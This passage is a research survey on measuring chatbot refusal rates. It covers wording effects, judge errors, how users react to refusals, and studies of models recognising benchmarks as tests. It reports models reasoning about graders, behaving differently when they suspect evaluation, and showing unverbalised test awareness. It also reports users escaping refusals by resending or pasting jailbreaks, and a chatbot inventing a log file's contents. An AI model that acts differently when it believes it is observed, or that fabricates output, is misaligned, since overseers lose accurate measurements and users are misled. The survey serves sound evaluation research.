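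The same model would answer every prompt several times, with the same system prompt, settings and filters. One judge would label all the answers without seeing which version of the request produced each one. The effect of wording would be the average difference in refusal rate between the two versions.

Testing each wording more than once matters because a model can respond differently to identical text. Kireyev found ten conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo received the same request, word for word, for a story based on the film *Encanto*. It refused nine times and answered once. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two attempts will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who tests each wording only once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of wording.

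For n pairs and m attempts at each version, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

√[(s² + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n]

where p is the typical refusal rate and s is how much the true effect of wording varies from pair to pair. With 300 pairs, a refusal rate of 90% and s of 20 points, one attempt per version gives a margin of error of about 5.3 points. Ten attempts reduce it to about 2.7. Beyond that, extra attempts help little, and the researchers would do better to add more pairs.

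A fuller version of the experiment could separate style from detail by writing each request as a command and as a casual message, each with and without the user's background facts. Comparing the casual messages with the commands would show the effect of style, and comparing the versions with and without the facts would show the effect of detail.

No study here does all of this. The one-word substitutions by Zhang and colleagues come close in some respects. On one set of harmful benchmark prompts, they lowered the refusal rates of four small Qwen models by 9 to 20 percentage points. A different judge found falls of 8 to 19 points, so the result does not depend on one judge's labels. But the test included only prompts that the models had refused, so the refusal rate could only fall. Replacing one word also changes a benchmark prompt much less than rewriting it as a person might type it.

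Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, reworded whole sentences. They took 2,000 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from three benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each, some with softer or harsher keywords. Filtering left about 10,000 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They computed a "confusion" score from differences in the meaning of individual words, the probabilities the model gave those words, and how predictable each prompt was as a whole. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%, but about 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

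This suggests that one model may be much less consistent than another with the same refusal rate. However, a higher score also means that the refused and accepted prompts differ more, so treating them differently could be more reasonable. The study has other weaknesses as a test of wording. It used a fairly loose measure of embedding similarity, not human readers, to check that paraphrases kept their meaning. The models gave one fixed answer to each prompt, and the study identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry". None of the paraphrases came from chatbot users.

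Other studies have different limitations. Uppaal and colleagues gave each ambiguous request five wordings, but all of them were synthetic. Golchin and Wetter's rewrites sometimes changed a request's setting as well as its wording.

WildChat may contain some of the natural pairs that these studies lack. Deshmukh and colleagues identified 100,200 pairs in which a later story prompt was an edited version of an earlier one. The edits included 15,586 word replacements that didn't change the story's content. Comparing refusals before and after such edits would test wording that people chose themselves. But users may edit a prompt because a model has just refused it. If that refusal was partly due to chance, the next attempt would succeed more often even if the new words made no difference. A researcher could avoid this problem by resending both versions to a model several times each.

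The evidence that the kind of request matters is much stronger than the evidence about natural wording. Refusal rates differ by tens of percentage points between kinds of harmful request, and roughly twelvefold between explicit and other stories. Single words can also change a small model's refusal rate by 10 or 20 points. But nobody has yet measured how much refusal rates would change if benchmark requests were worded the way users would word them.

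### Judge errors when refusals are rare

Even a well-designed comparison can go wrong if the judge makes mistakes, especially in a log where refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 1% of requests. The judge recognises 95% of refusals, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly labels 1% of ordinary answers as refusals, which is its false-positive rate. The measured refusal rate is then

0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.94%

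The judge's reported rate for the log is nearly twice the true rate, and just over half of the responses it counts as refusals are ordinary answers. On a benchmark where the model refuses 94% of prompts, the same judge would report 89.4%. It would therefore overstate the refusal rate in the log and understate it on the benchmark.

If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can recover the true rate:

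true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (1.94 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 0.5% would raise the estimate to 1.5%, and assuming 1.5% would lower it to about 0.5%. People would have to check roughly 9,500 ordinary answers to estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 points.

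Few studies check nearly that many replies. Li and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 replies, and the two agreed on whether the model had complied in 95 of them. This reasonably supports their finding that models did not comply with 77% of harmful prompts. The same check would be far too small for a log with a 2% refusal rate, because a judge that made no mistakes on 100 ordinary answers could still mislabel up to about 3% of such answers as refusals.

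Judge errors also affect ratios more than differences. If Beam's judge had the error rates in the example above, the true refusal rates would be about 1.4% for Beam and 3.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, instead of the reported 2.3% and 4.3%. The difference would remain about two points, but GPT-OSS-120B would refuse 2.5 times as often as Beam instead of 1.9 times. The ratio between explicit and other stories is similarly uncertain, because correcting for the same errors would lower the 1.9% refusal rate for other stories to about 1% but hardly change the 23% for explicit ones.

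Judges disagree often enough on real conversations for this to matter. Kireyev's two judges disagreed on 11% of first replies. At least one judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them has an error rate of 5.5% or more. Most of his samples had a refusal rate below 11%. However, he deliberately included many sensitive conversations, and the judges might agree more often on ordinary ones.

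By contrast, Zhang and colleagues had judges from three model families each label 250 responses twice, and all six labels matched for 98% of the responses. Their task was easier, because they looked only for explicit statements of refusal in the answers of small models. A judge may therefore make more mistakes on a benchmark than on a log, or the reverse, so using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out.

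The refusal rates below are based on Kireyev's counts for first messages above his sensitivity cutoff. His main labels came mostly from GPT-5.4-mini, and he repeated the analysis with WildGuard alone.

| Model and WildChat sample | Refusal rate, main labels | Refusal rate, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o, sensitive sample | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general traffic | 13.3% | 4.6% |
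| GPT-4o-mini, sensitive sample | 4.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o-mini refused more than three times as often in general traffic as in the sensitive sample according to the main labels, but about equally often in both according to WildGuard. Kireyev thinks GPT-4o-mini gave many soft refusals in general traffic, such as declining one thing and offering another, which the two judges labelled differently. A researcher with only the main labels might have tried to explain the gap by a difference in wording.

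Scores from stronger models can differ too. Kim and colleagues had three of these models score ten answers by Llama 4 to a question about sending pornography to strangers. Gemini 3.1 counted four answers that should have been refusals, GPT 5.5 counted three and Claude Opus 4.7 counted one. GPT 5.5 was the strictest on a question about getting around a platform's restrictions, where it counted five, Gemini 3.1 three and Claude Opus 4.7 one.

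Because refusals are rare in a log, people can check most of the important labels by hand. With the error rates above, the judge would flag 1,940 of 100,000 replies, and reading all of those would remove the 990 false alarms. The 50 refusals that the judge missed would be much harder to find among the other 98,060 replies, but leaving them out would lower the estimated refusal rate only from 1% to 0.95%.

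## Whether models recognise benchmark prompts as tests

Benchmark refusal rates could mislead if models recognise tests and behave more carefully in them, because such models would refuse more harmful requests on a benchmark than they do after release. Wording the prompts exactly as users would might not solve the problem, since a model could also recognise a test from its format or from the lack of any earlier conversation.

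Researchers call this evaluation awareness, but they use the term for several things. A model may be able to identify a transcript as a test when asked. It may also mention the possibility unprompted in its reasoning, the text that many recent models write before they answer. Neither distorts a refusal rate unless the model also acts differently as a result.

The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real use, but not whether they act on the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that most measures of awareness did not correlate with each other, so a high score on one is weak evidence about the others.

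### What GPT-5.2 recognised

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 to find out whether replayed conversations look more natural to a model than ordinary tests do. They gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

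| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against developers) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
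| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but in some of them its responses rarely mentioned this unprompted. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved school assignments or users informally trying out the model.

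The 99% figures can't be applied to AdvBench, because none of these tests was a refusal benchmark. A one-line request for help with fraud contains no solution.py, so it might be harder to identify as a test, or easier if few real users are so blunt. GPT-5.2 also saw whole transcripts, including the answers, which is more than a model has when it decides whether to refuse.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests. The model's internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this does not show that the difference affects its answers.

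### Mentions of testing on refusal benchmarks

Researchers can read the full reasoning of open models, and on refusal benchmarks this reasoning often mentions that the prompt might be a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) tested three models on 100 HarmBench prompts. The reasoning mentioned a possible test in 22.9% of cases for QwQ-32B, 13.0% for Qwen3-32B and 7.1% for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark. It used SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which consists of harmful tasks for models with tools.

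LatchBio's company blog post *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* quotes the Chinese model Kimi K3's reasoning on a biosecurity refusal benchmark: "presumably this is a safety eval checking whether the model refuses". The post also describes the model reasoning about a grader that did not exist.

The style of the prompts may affect how often models recognise a test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested an open model at different stages of its training, using 444 prompts from AdvBench and four other benchmarks. The model mentioned testing least often on FORTRESS, whose prompts are more realistic and give more context. This fits the view that AdvBench's blunt prompts make it recognisable as a test, although the benchmarks also differ in topic.

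A model that writes "the user might be testing me" may only suspect that an ordinary user is trying to get around its rules. It hasn't necessarily recognised a benchmark, as a commenter on that post pointed out. Real users do try to get around the rules, so extra caution for that reason would also appear after release and would bias the benchmark less. But such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

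### Whether awareness changes refusals

Models refuse more often when their reasoning mentions a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 52 harmful FORTRESS prompts. The model refused 63.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% when it did not. Part of this gap could arise because the model also tends to refuse the prompts that lead it to mention a test. Weighting every prompt equally shrinks the gap from 27 points to about 21, so differences between prompts explain only some of it.

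If the mention of a test causes the extra refusals, then

increase in the benchmark refusal rate = a · d

where a is the share of runs that mention a test and d is the difference in refusal rate between those runs and the rest. For Qwen3-32B, a was 37% and d was 27 points, so the refusal rate was 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been (46.3% instead of 36.3%). This is probably an unusually large effect, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that had produced the most mentions of testing. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence* cites an earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which about 3% to 6% of runs mentioned a test and those runs had refusal rates 3 to 18 points higher. The formula then gives an increase of only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

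Zhuang and Aranguri also tested whether suspecting a test causes refusals. They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, then let the model continue. The refusal rate rose from 42.3% in the original runs to 58.7% after "Wait, the user might be testing me". It was 48.8% when the sentence described a test of the model's ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% when it described a test of its ability to refuse, so the supposed purpose of the test made a large difference. The experiment had no neutral sentence for comparison, so some of the increase may come from the interruption itself. The mention of refusing may also have directly suggested a refusal.

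Feng and colleagues found that mentioning a test may matter much less than these results imply. In QwQ-32B, they identified neurons, the small units that make up a model, whose activity changed when the reasoning mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such mentions. Holding more of them also reduced refusals, even in SORRY-Bench runs that had never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 lowered the refusal rate in those runs from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

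They then estimated how much of the fall in refusals came from each possible cause. The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10%. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which does not depend on whether the model recognises the prompt as a test. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from awareness that the model does not express or from other internal changes. When refusals fall in an experiment that suppresses awareness, the experiment may therefore have partly weakened the model's ability to refuse.

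Awareness can also make a model comply more. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered their three models to make them more or less likely to mention a test, they saw no significant change in how often the models carried out HarmBench requests. They suspected that their judge might have missed partial refusals, so they gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required a tool, such as forging a transcript from a real university, and counted how often each model used the tool.

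| Model | Unaltered | Less aware of tests | More aware of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-derived model | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

All three models complied more when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested, though Qwen3-32B barely changed. One possible reason is that a model treats a test as harmless because nothing in it is real. Consistent with this, the unaltered models complied more often when the university was obviously fictional. If so, a benchmark could make a model look less safe than it is. Reducing awareness made QwQ-32B comply less, but Feng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B refused less after their own change to it. The studies used different tasks and methods, so the direction of the effect isn't settled even for this one model.

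Telling models openly that they are being tested also seems to have mixed effects. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft post, reports that telling models safety researchers would review their answers lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate for harmful requests by about 34 points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 22. This is weak evidence, since LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against AI-written work. The announcement may also have made the requests seem legitimate, which could lower refusals even if knowing about the test had no effect.

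### Evidence from system cards

Anthropic's safety reports contain similar experiments on leading models, but they use long, invented scenarios and measure misbehaviour instead of refusals. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 10% to 15% of these scenarios, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

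Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on a later Claude model, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one internal signal of awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, but suppressing other such signals had much smaller effects. These results make it plausible that awareness of being tested makes Claude models behave better in tests. They don't show whether, or by how much, it raises refusal rates on single harmful requests.

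Counting remarks about tests will also miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied this problem in models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 points in coding style remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that such a gap can persist but doesn't establish that ordinary models have one.

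### Benchmark prompts in the training data

A model might also do unusually well on a benchmark because its training data included the prompts, or close copies, with refusals as the correct answers. It could have learned to refuse those requests without recognising them as tests. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and newer safety datasets often reuse old prompts. Outsiders usually can't check this, since most companies keep their training data private.

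High scores alone cannot show whether models recognise benchmark prompts as tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for six models on the older public tests of over-refusal. Training on those prompts could produce this result, but so could a general improvement in judgement. Golchin and Wetter found a large rise in compliance after rewriting AdvBench, but this result is just as ambiguous, because their rewrites both removed the overt cues and made the prompts unfamiliar and perhaps less like a test.

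Familiarity with the prompts cannot fully explain how models behave on tests. GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's private tests almost as reliably as the public ones, so it probably did not need to have seen the questions before to recognise them. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to over 99% of the new, less explicit requests that Anthropic generated. It could not have memorised these requests, though they may still have looked like tests.

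Training data can also teach a model to talk about tests. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence* examined DeepSeek-R1's answers to 6,735 safety prompts, which OLMo 3's developers had used in an early stage of training. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned testing in 21% of these answers. OLMo 3 may therefore mention testing partly because it copied DeepSeek-R1, rather than because it recognised a test.

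To separate familiarity from test recognition, researchers could write new harmful requests that match published ones in topic, severity and style. They would then present both sets in a bare test format and within a realistic conversation that doesn't change what the user wants. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | Test format | Realistic conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 96% | 90% |
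| New prompts | 88% | 82% |

In this example, familiarity raises refusals by 8 points in both settings, and the test format raises them by 6 points for both sets of prompts. The two rows would be the same if only test recognition mattered, and the two columns would be the same if only familiarity mattered.

A model might recognise a test because it had seen the prompt before, and placing the prompt in a realistic conversation might not hide that, which would make the results harder to interpret. Researchers with an open model could test this by adding a random half of the new prompts, paired with refusals, to its training data. Higher refusal rates on that half than on the other would show the effect of familiarity. If the model also mentioned testing more often on the familiar prompts, or if its internal activity looked more like its activity in known tests, familiarity might be increasing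 refusals partly by helping the model recognise the test.

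## What users do after a refusal

A benchmark test ends with the model's answer, but a real user can respond to a refusal. Someone whose chatbot declines to explain how to pick a lock might leave, resend the request unchanged, reword it, explain that they have locked themselves out, argue that the refusal is silly, or ask for less, such as the name of the tool a locksmith would use. Some people paste in a jailbreak, a ready-made text that others have shared for getting around a model's rules.

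A refusal prevents very little if the user gets the help on a second attempt. A user with a harmless request may also give up after one mistaken refusal and get no help with the task at all. Researchers have scripted some of these reactions to test models. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulate users who explain themselves, reword the request or push back, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tests smaller requests made after a refusal. Researchers need logs to find out how often real people react in each way.

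### A natural experiment in chat logs

Kireyev studied whether a refusal makes people stop. A company could test this by refusing some users at random, but it would then have to help others with requests it normally refuses. He instead compared near-identical requests that were refused or answered by chance, as when GPT-4 Turbo refused most copies of the *Encanto* request but answered one. If people behave differently after the refusals than after the answers, the refusals are probably the reason.

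He divided the logs into 19 pools. Each pool contained one model's conversations from one of three sources: LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat's general traffic or a sample of sensitive WildChat conversations. For each conversation, he recorded whether the model refused the first message and whether the user then sent another. He analysed only conversations whose first message scored above a low cutoff on OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated there. Thirteen pools had enough data for a precise estimate.

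Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole comparison, so Kireyev also adjusted for what people had asked. He trained models to predict two things from each first message's embedding and moderation score: e, the chance of a refusal, and m, the chance that the user would continue if the chatbot answered. The estimated effect of a refusal is

effect = [Σ over refused (Y − m) − Σ over answered (e / (1 − e)) · (Y − m)] / R

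where Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, and R is the number of refused conversations. The sum over refused conversations compares each user with what similar users do after an answer. The sum over answered conversations corrects for errors in those predictions, and it gives more weight to requests that the model was likely to refuse.

In one refused *Encanto* conversation, m was 0.293 and the user sent nothing more, which subtracts 0.293 from the numerator. In the conversation where the model answered the same request, e was 0.497 and m was 0.371. That user also sent nothing more, so the prediction m was again too high, and the correction adds 0.367 to the numerator. The two values of m differ because they came from models trained on different parts of the data. The result over all 36,410 conversations in that pool was a fall of 13.4 percentage points.

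### Why the raw gap misleads

Without this adjustment, refusals can seem to drive away far more people than they do. In the invented example below, 1,000 users type something shocking to see what happens, and another 1,000 have a real task. The model refuses the first group much more often, but those users seldom stay long whether or not it refuses.

| | Refused | Answered | Continue after a refusal | Continue after an answer |
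|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking lines | 600 | 400 | 17% | 20% |
| Real tasks | 100 | 900 | 47% | 50% |
| All | 700 | 1,300 | 21% | 41% |

A refusal lowers continuation by three points in each group, but the gap in the bottom row is about 20 points, mostly because most refused users were going to leave anyway.

Kireyev found that users of Koala-13B, an open chat model from 2023, continued 21 percentage points less often after refusals than after answers. After adjustment, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. Adjustment can also reverse a difference, as it did in the sensitive sample for GPT-4o-mini. Before adjustment, people continued about 2 points more often after refusals than after answers. After adjustment, they continued about 5 points less often, although that estimate is also uncertain.

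The adjustment works only if the embedding and the moderation score capture everything that affects both refusals and continuation. For example, if impatient users tend to write in a style that draws more refusals, the result could still be biased. In six of the 13 pools, such a hidden factor could overturn the finding only if it at least tripled the odds of a refusal in one matched conversation relative to the other. A weaker factor could overturn it in the remaining pools, in some cases because they contain few matched pairs with different outcomes.

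### How much a refusal reduces continuation

A refusal clearly made users less likely to continue in seven of the 13 pools, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The percentages in the middle columns below are approximate and come from Kireyev's estimates and his calculations of how many labelling errors would cancel each effect.

| Model and log | Continued after a refusal | Expected after an answer | Effect in points (95% interval) |
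|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), sensitive WildChat | 17% | 34% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), sensitive WildChat | 14% | 27% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33B, LMSYS | 18% | 30% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), sensitive WildChat | 21% | 31% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat | 11% | 18% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13B, LMSYS | 23% | 30% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
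| GPT-4o, sensitive WildChat | 7% | 10% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

With the two oldest GPT-4 models, a refusal roughly halved the chance that the user sent another message. But about two thirds or more of these conversations would have ended even after an answer. Finding many users in a log who left after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the refusal made them leave.

Both GPT-4o rows describe the same version of the model, but the effect was 2.6 times as large in general traffic. Kireyev attributes this to differences between the users. The gap also arises partly because people in the sensitive sample seldom continued after any response. As a share of those who would have continued, the losses were much closer, at about 42% and 29%.

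The six pools without a clear effect do not show that those users were indifferent to refusals. Only about 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower the rate. For GPT-4o-mini in the sensitive sample, the interval runs from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.8. Llama-13B, which had no chat or safety training, gave the most convincing evidence of no effect, but the result became a small fall when WildGuard alone labelled the refusals. Using WildGuard alone also reduced the effect for Vicuna-13B to 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

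The method also works badly on the most cautious models. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of its sensitive conversations, and it refused so predictably that few similar requests received answers, so Kireyev had to leave it out of the 13 models.

The length of a refusal may also matter. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, refusals shorter than the median lowered continuation by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6, although the intervals overlap. Longer refusals may keep people in the conversation by giving a reason or suggesting an alternative.

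An experiment gives this idea limited support. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 chatbot responses. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The chatbot refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, not because a policy forbade an answer. The study also measured satisfaction, and a dissatisfied user may still try again.

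### What people write next

The 13 pools contain 22,242 conversations that began with a refusal. In 3,046 of them, or about 14%, the user sent another message. Kireyev used GPT-5.4-mini to sort these follow-ups by type, along with 2,000 messages that users sent after an answer. The table leaves out empty messages.

| Type of follow-up | After a refusal, all 13 pools | After an answer, all 13 pools | After a refusal, GPT-3.5 pool |
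|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or rewording the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 60.8% |
| Jailbreak attempt or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Complaint without a retry | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

People return to the same request even more often after an answer than after a refusal, because the top row then includes ordinary refinements, such as asking for a longer story. Escalation, by contrast, was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common. The escalation category covers threats, manipulation and role-play as well as circulating jailbreaks, so the 19.5% does not show how many people pasted a jailbreak text.

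Combining these shares with the 14% who continued gives rough estimates for every 1,000 refused conversations. About 863 ended at the refusal. The user retried or reworded the request in 69, escalated in 23, sent an empty message in 18, and complained in 10. In the remaining 17 or so, the user went on to something else.

Kireyev gives a separate breakdown only for the sensitive GPT-3.5 pool, where 78% of the non-empty follow-ups retried or escalated the request. Since the figure for all 13 pools is also 78%, the other 12 must average about the same, though individual pools could differ a lot. GPT-3.5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo each accounted for about 28% of the follow-ups (calculated from the rates above), while GPT-4.1-mini accounted for only 1–2%.

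Empty messages made up 41% of the follow-ups after a refusal in the GPT-3.5 pool, compared with at most 5.5% in every other pool. An empty message prompts the model to respond again, much like the "try again" button in some chatbots. In a spot check, Kireyev found that the model often supplied the content it had just refused. The model's refusals were typically a single stock sentence of about 62 characters, so asking again took almost no effort.

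Empty messages explain why GPT-3.5 was the only model whose users seemed to continue much more often after a refusal. Kireyev counted an empty message as continuing. By that count, about 33% of users continued after a refusal, compared with an expected 25% after an answer, a difference of 8.2 points. Without the empty messages, the figures would be roughly 19% and 24%. Refusals may therefore have discouraged some of these users while others kept asking for a new answer.

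The rise of 8.2 points is also much less certain than a pool of 29,936 conversations would suggest, because three quarters of them came from network addresses that appeared more than once. If every conversation were independent, the interval would run from 6.0 to 10.3 points. Once Kireyev allowed for repeat users, it ran from −5.9 to 22.2, which includes zero.

### Resending in a new conversation

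A person who closes a conversation after a refusal may open a new one and send the same text again. Deshmukh and colleagues could see this in WildChat because they linked similar story prompts across conversations. They grouped prompts that shared long stretches of wording, then connected each one to the most similar earlier prompt in its group. They call the result an edit tree because one story idea can branch into many versions.

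After a model refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of the next prompts were resends, meaning that the user sent essentially the same text again within two hours. After a model answered, 8% of the next prompts were resends, perhaps because some users wanted another version of a story they liked. If people would have resent the refused prompts at that 8% rate anyway, refusals caused about half of the resends that followed them.

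For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal succeeded, meaning they were not refused again. Where the user resends the text seems to matter a lot. Among users who had tried both, 28% of resends succeeded in a new conversation and 7% in the same one. The 36% can be higher than both figures because it also covers users who only tried one of the two. In the same conversation, the earlier refusal is still in the model's context, which may make another more likely. These users also chose where to resend, so the prompts they took to a new conversation may have been less likely to be refused anyway.

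Kireyev's results are harder to interpret because he treats each conversation separately. A user who is refused, opens a new chat and sends the same request again counts as having left. This may be common. In the pool for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, 93% of conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. In the three largest sensitive WildChat pools, roughly four in five of the closely matched pairs came from a single address.

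One of those pairs consists of the same question about designing a war game, sent twice from one address in the same month. The model refused it in one conversation, which then ended, and answered it in the other, which continued. Under Kireyev's method, this pair counts as evidence that a refusal makes people stop, but the user may have closed the refused conversation and immediately tried again.

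Refusals by that version of GPT-4 Turbo ended about 13 extra conversations in every 100. If they also led 13 extra users in every 100 to retry in a new conversation, just as many people would have kept trying as without the refusals. Deshmukh and colleagues found nine extra resends in every 100 next prompts, but that figure covers only stories and leaves out people who sent no further prompt, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the 13. WildChat contains the times and addresses that researchers would need to follow people from one conversation to the next, but LMSYS-Chat-1M does not.

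Studies confined to one conversation could miss most retries of this kind. When Deshmukh and colleagues could link a story prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. They left out short requests for changes, such as "make it about a cat", which people usually send in the same conversation, so the share would be lower with those included.

Users also repeated prompts for reasons other than refusals, and many wanted more versions of the same scene. Models refuse explicit story prompts far more often than other story prompts, and the explicit ones also belong to larger edit trees. But even among trees with no refusals, the explicit ones were 1.54 times as large as the others.

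### Jailbreak texts before and after a refusal

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people who jailbreak usually do so from the start instead of waiting for a refusal. In 83.1% of the edit trees that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first one was at the root, the earliest prompt in the tree. This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that escalation became three times as common after a refusal.

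The way they built the trees may explain some of the difference. They compared only the first 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of each prompt, and grouped two prompts if

(three-token runs that both contain) / (different three-token runs in either) ≥ 0.5

Suppose a model refuses a 60-word request, and the user then pastes a 400-word jailbreak text in front of it. The first 300 tokens of the new prompt come from the pasted text, so they share almost nothing with the original request. The new prompt would start its own tree and count as a root, although the user wrote it in response to a refusal. The 83.1% is therefore probably too high. Most jailbreak prompts may still come first, because people who have been refused before have reason to prepare for the next refusal.

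### Rewording, explaining and asking for less

Much less is known about how often people reword a refused request. Kireyev's largest category combines rewording with resending, and Deshmukh and colleagues report how often users resend a prompt after a refusal but not how often they edit one.

Figures for all conversations give only a loose idea of what users do after a refusal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in the original WildChat. It labelled 26.51% of all messages as new attempts with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and 4.77% as repeats that added nothing. Excluding opening messages, which cannot be either, the shares are about 36% and 7%. Most of these people were probably trying to improve an answer they had already received. The researchers also counted a substantially reworded request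 as a new request, so neither figure would include some of the rewording that follows refusals.

Counting rephrased requests more accurately would require better labels. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort follow-up messages into six types, one of which was rephrasing. It chose the right type only 49% of the time on conversations in which people had labelled every turn. Rephrasing is hard to recognise because it depends on whether the user's aim has changed. Someone who first asks for a violent scene and then for a tense one may be rephrasing the request, asking for less or giving in.

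Users react in some of the same ways when a chatbot refuses because it lacks the ability to help. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) read 754 programming conversations from WildChat. In 450 of them, the user seemed to expect something the chatbot could not do, such as opening a web page. Some users accepted the refusal and pasted in the text themselves. When the chatbot declined to calculate an exact probability, one user asked for an approximation and got one. Another user kept asking to see a log file until the chatbot invented its contents.

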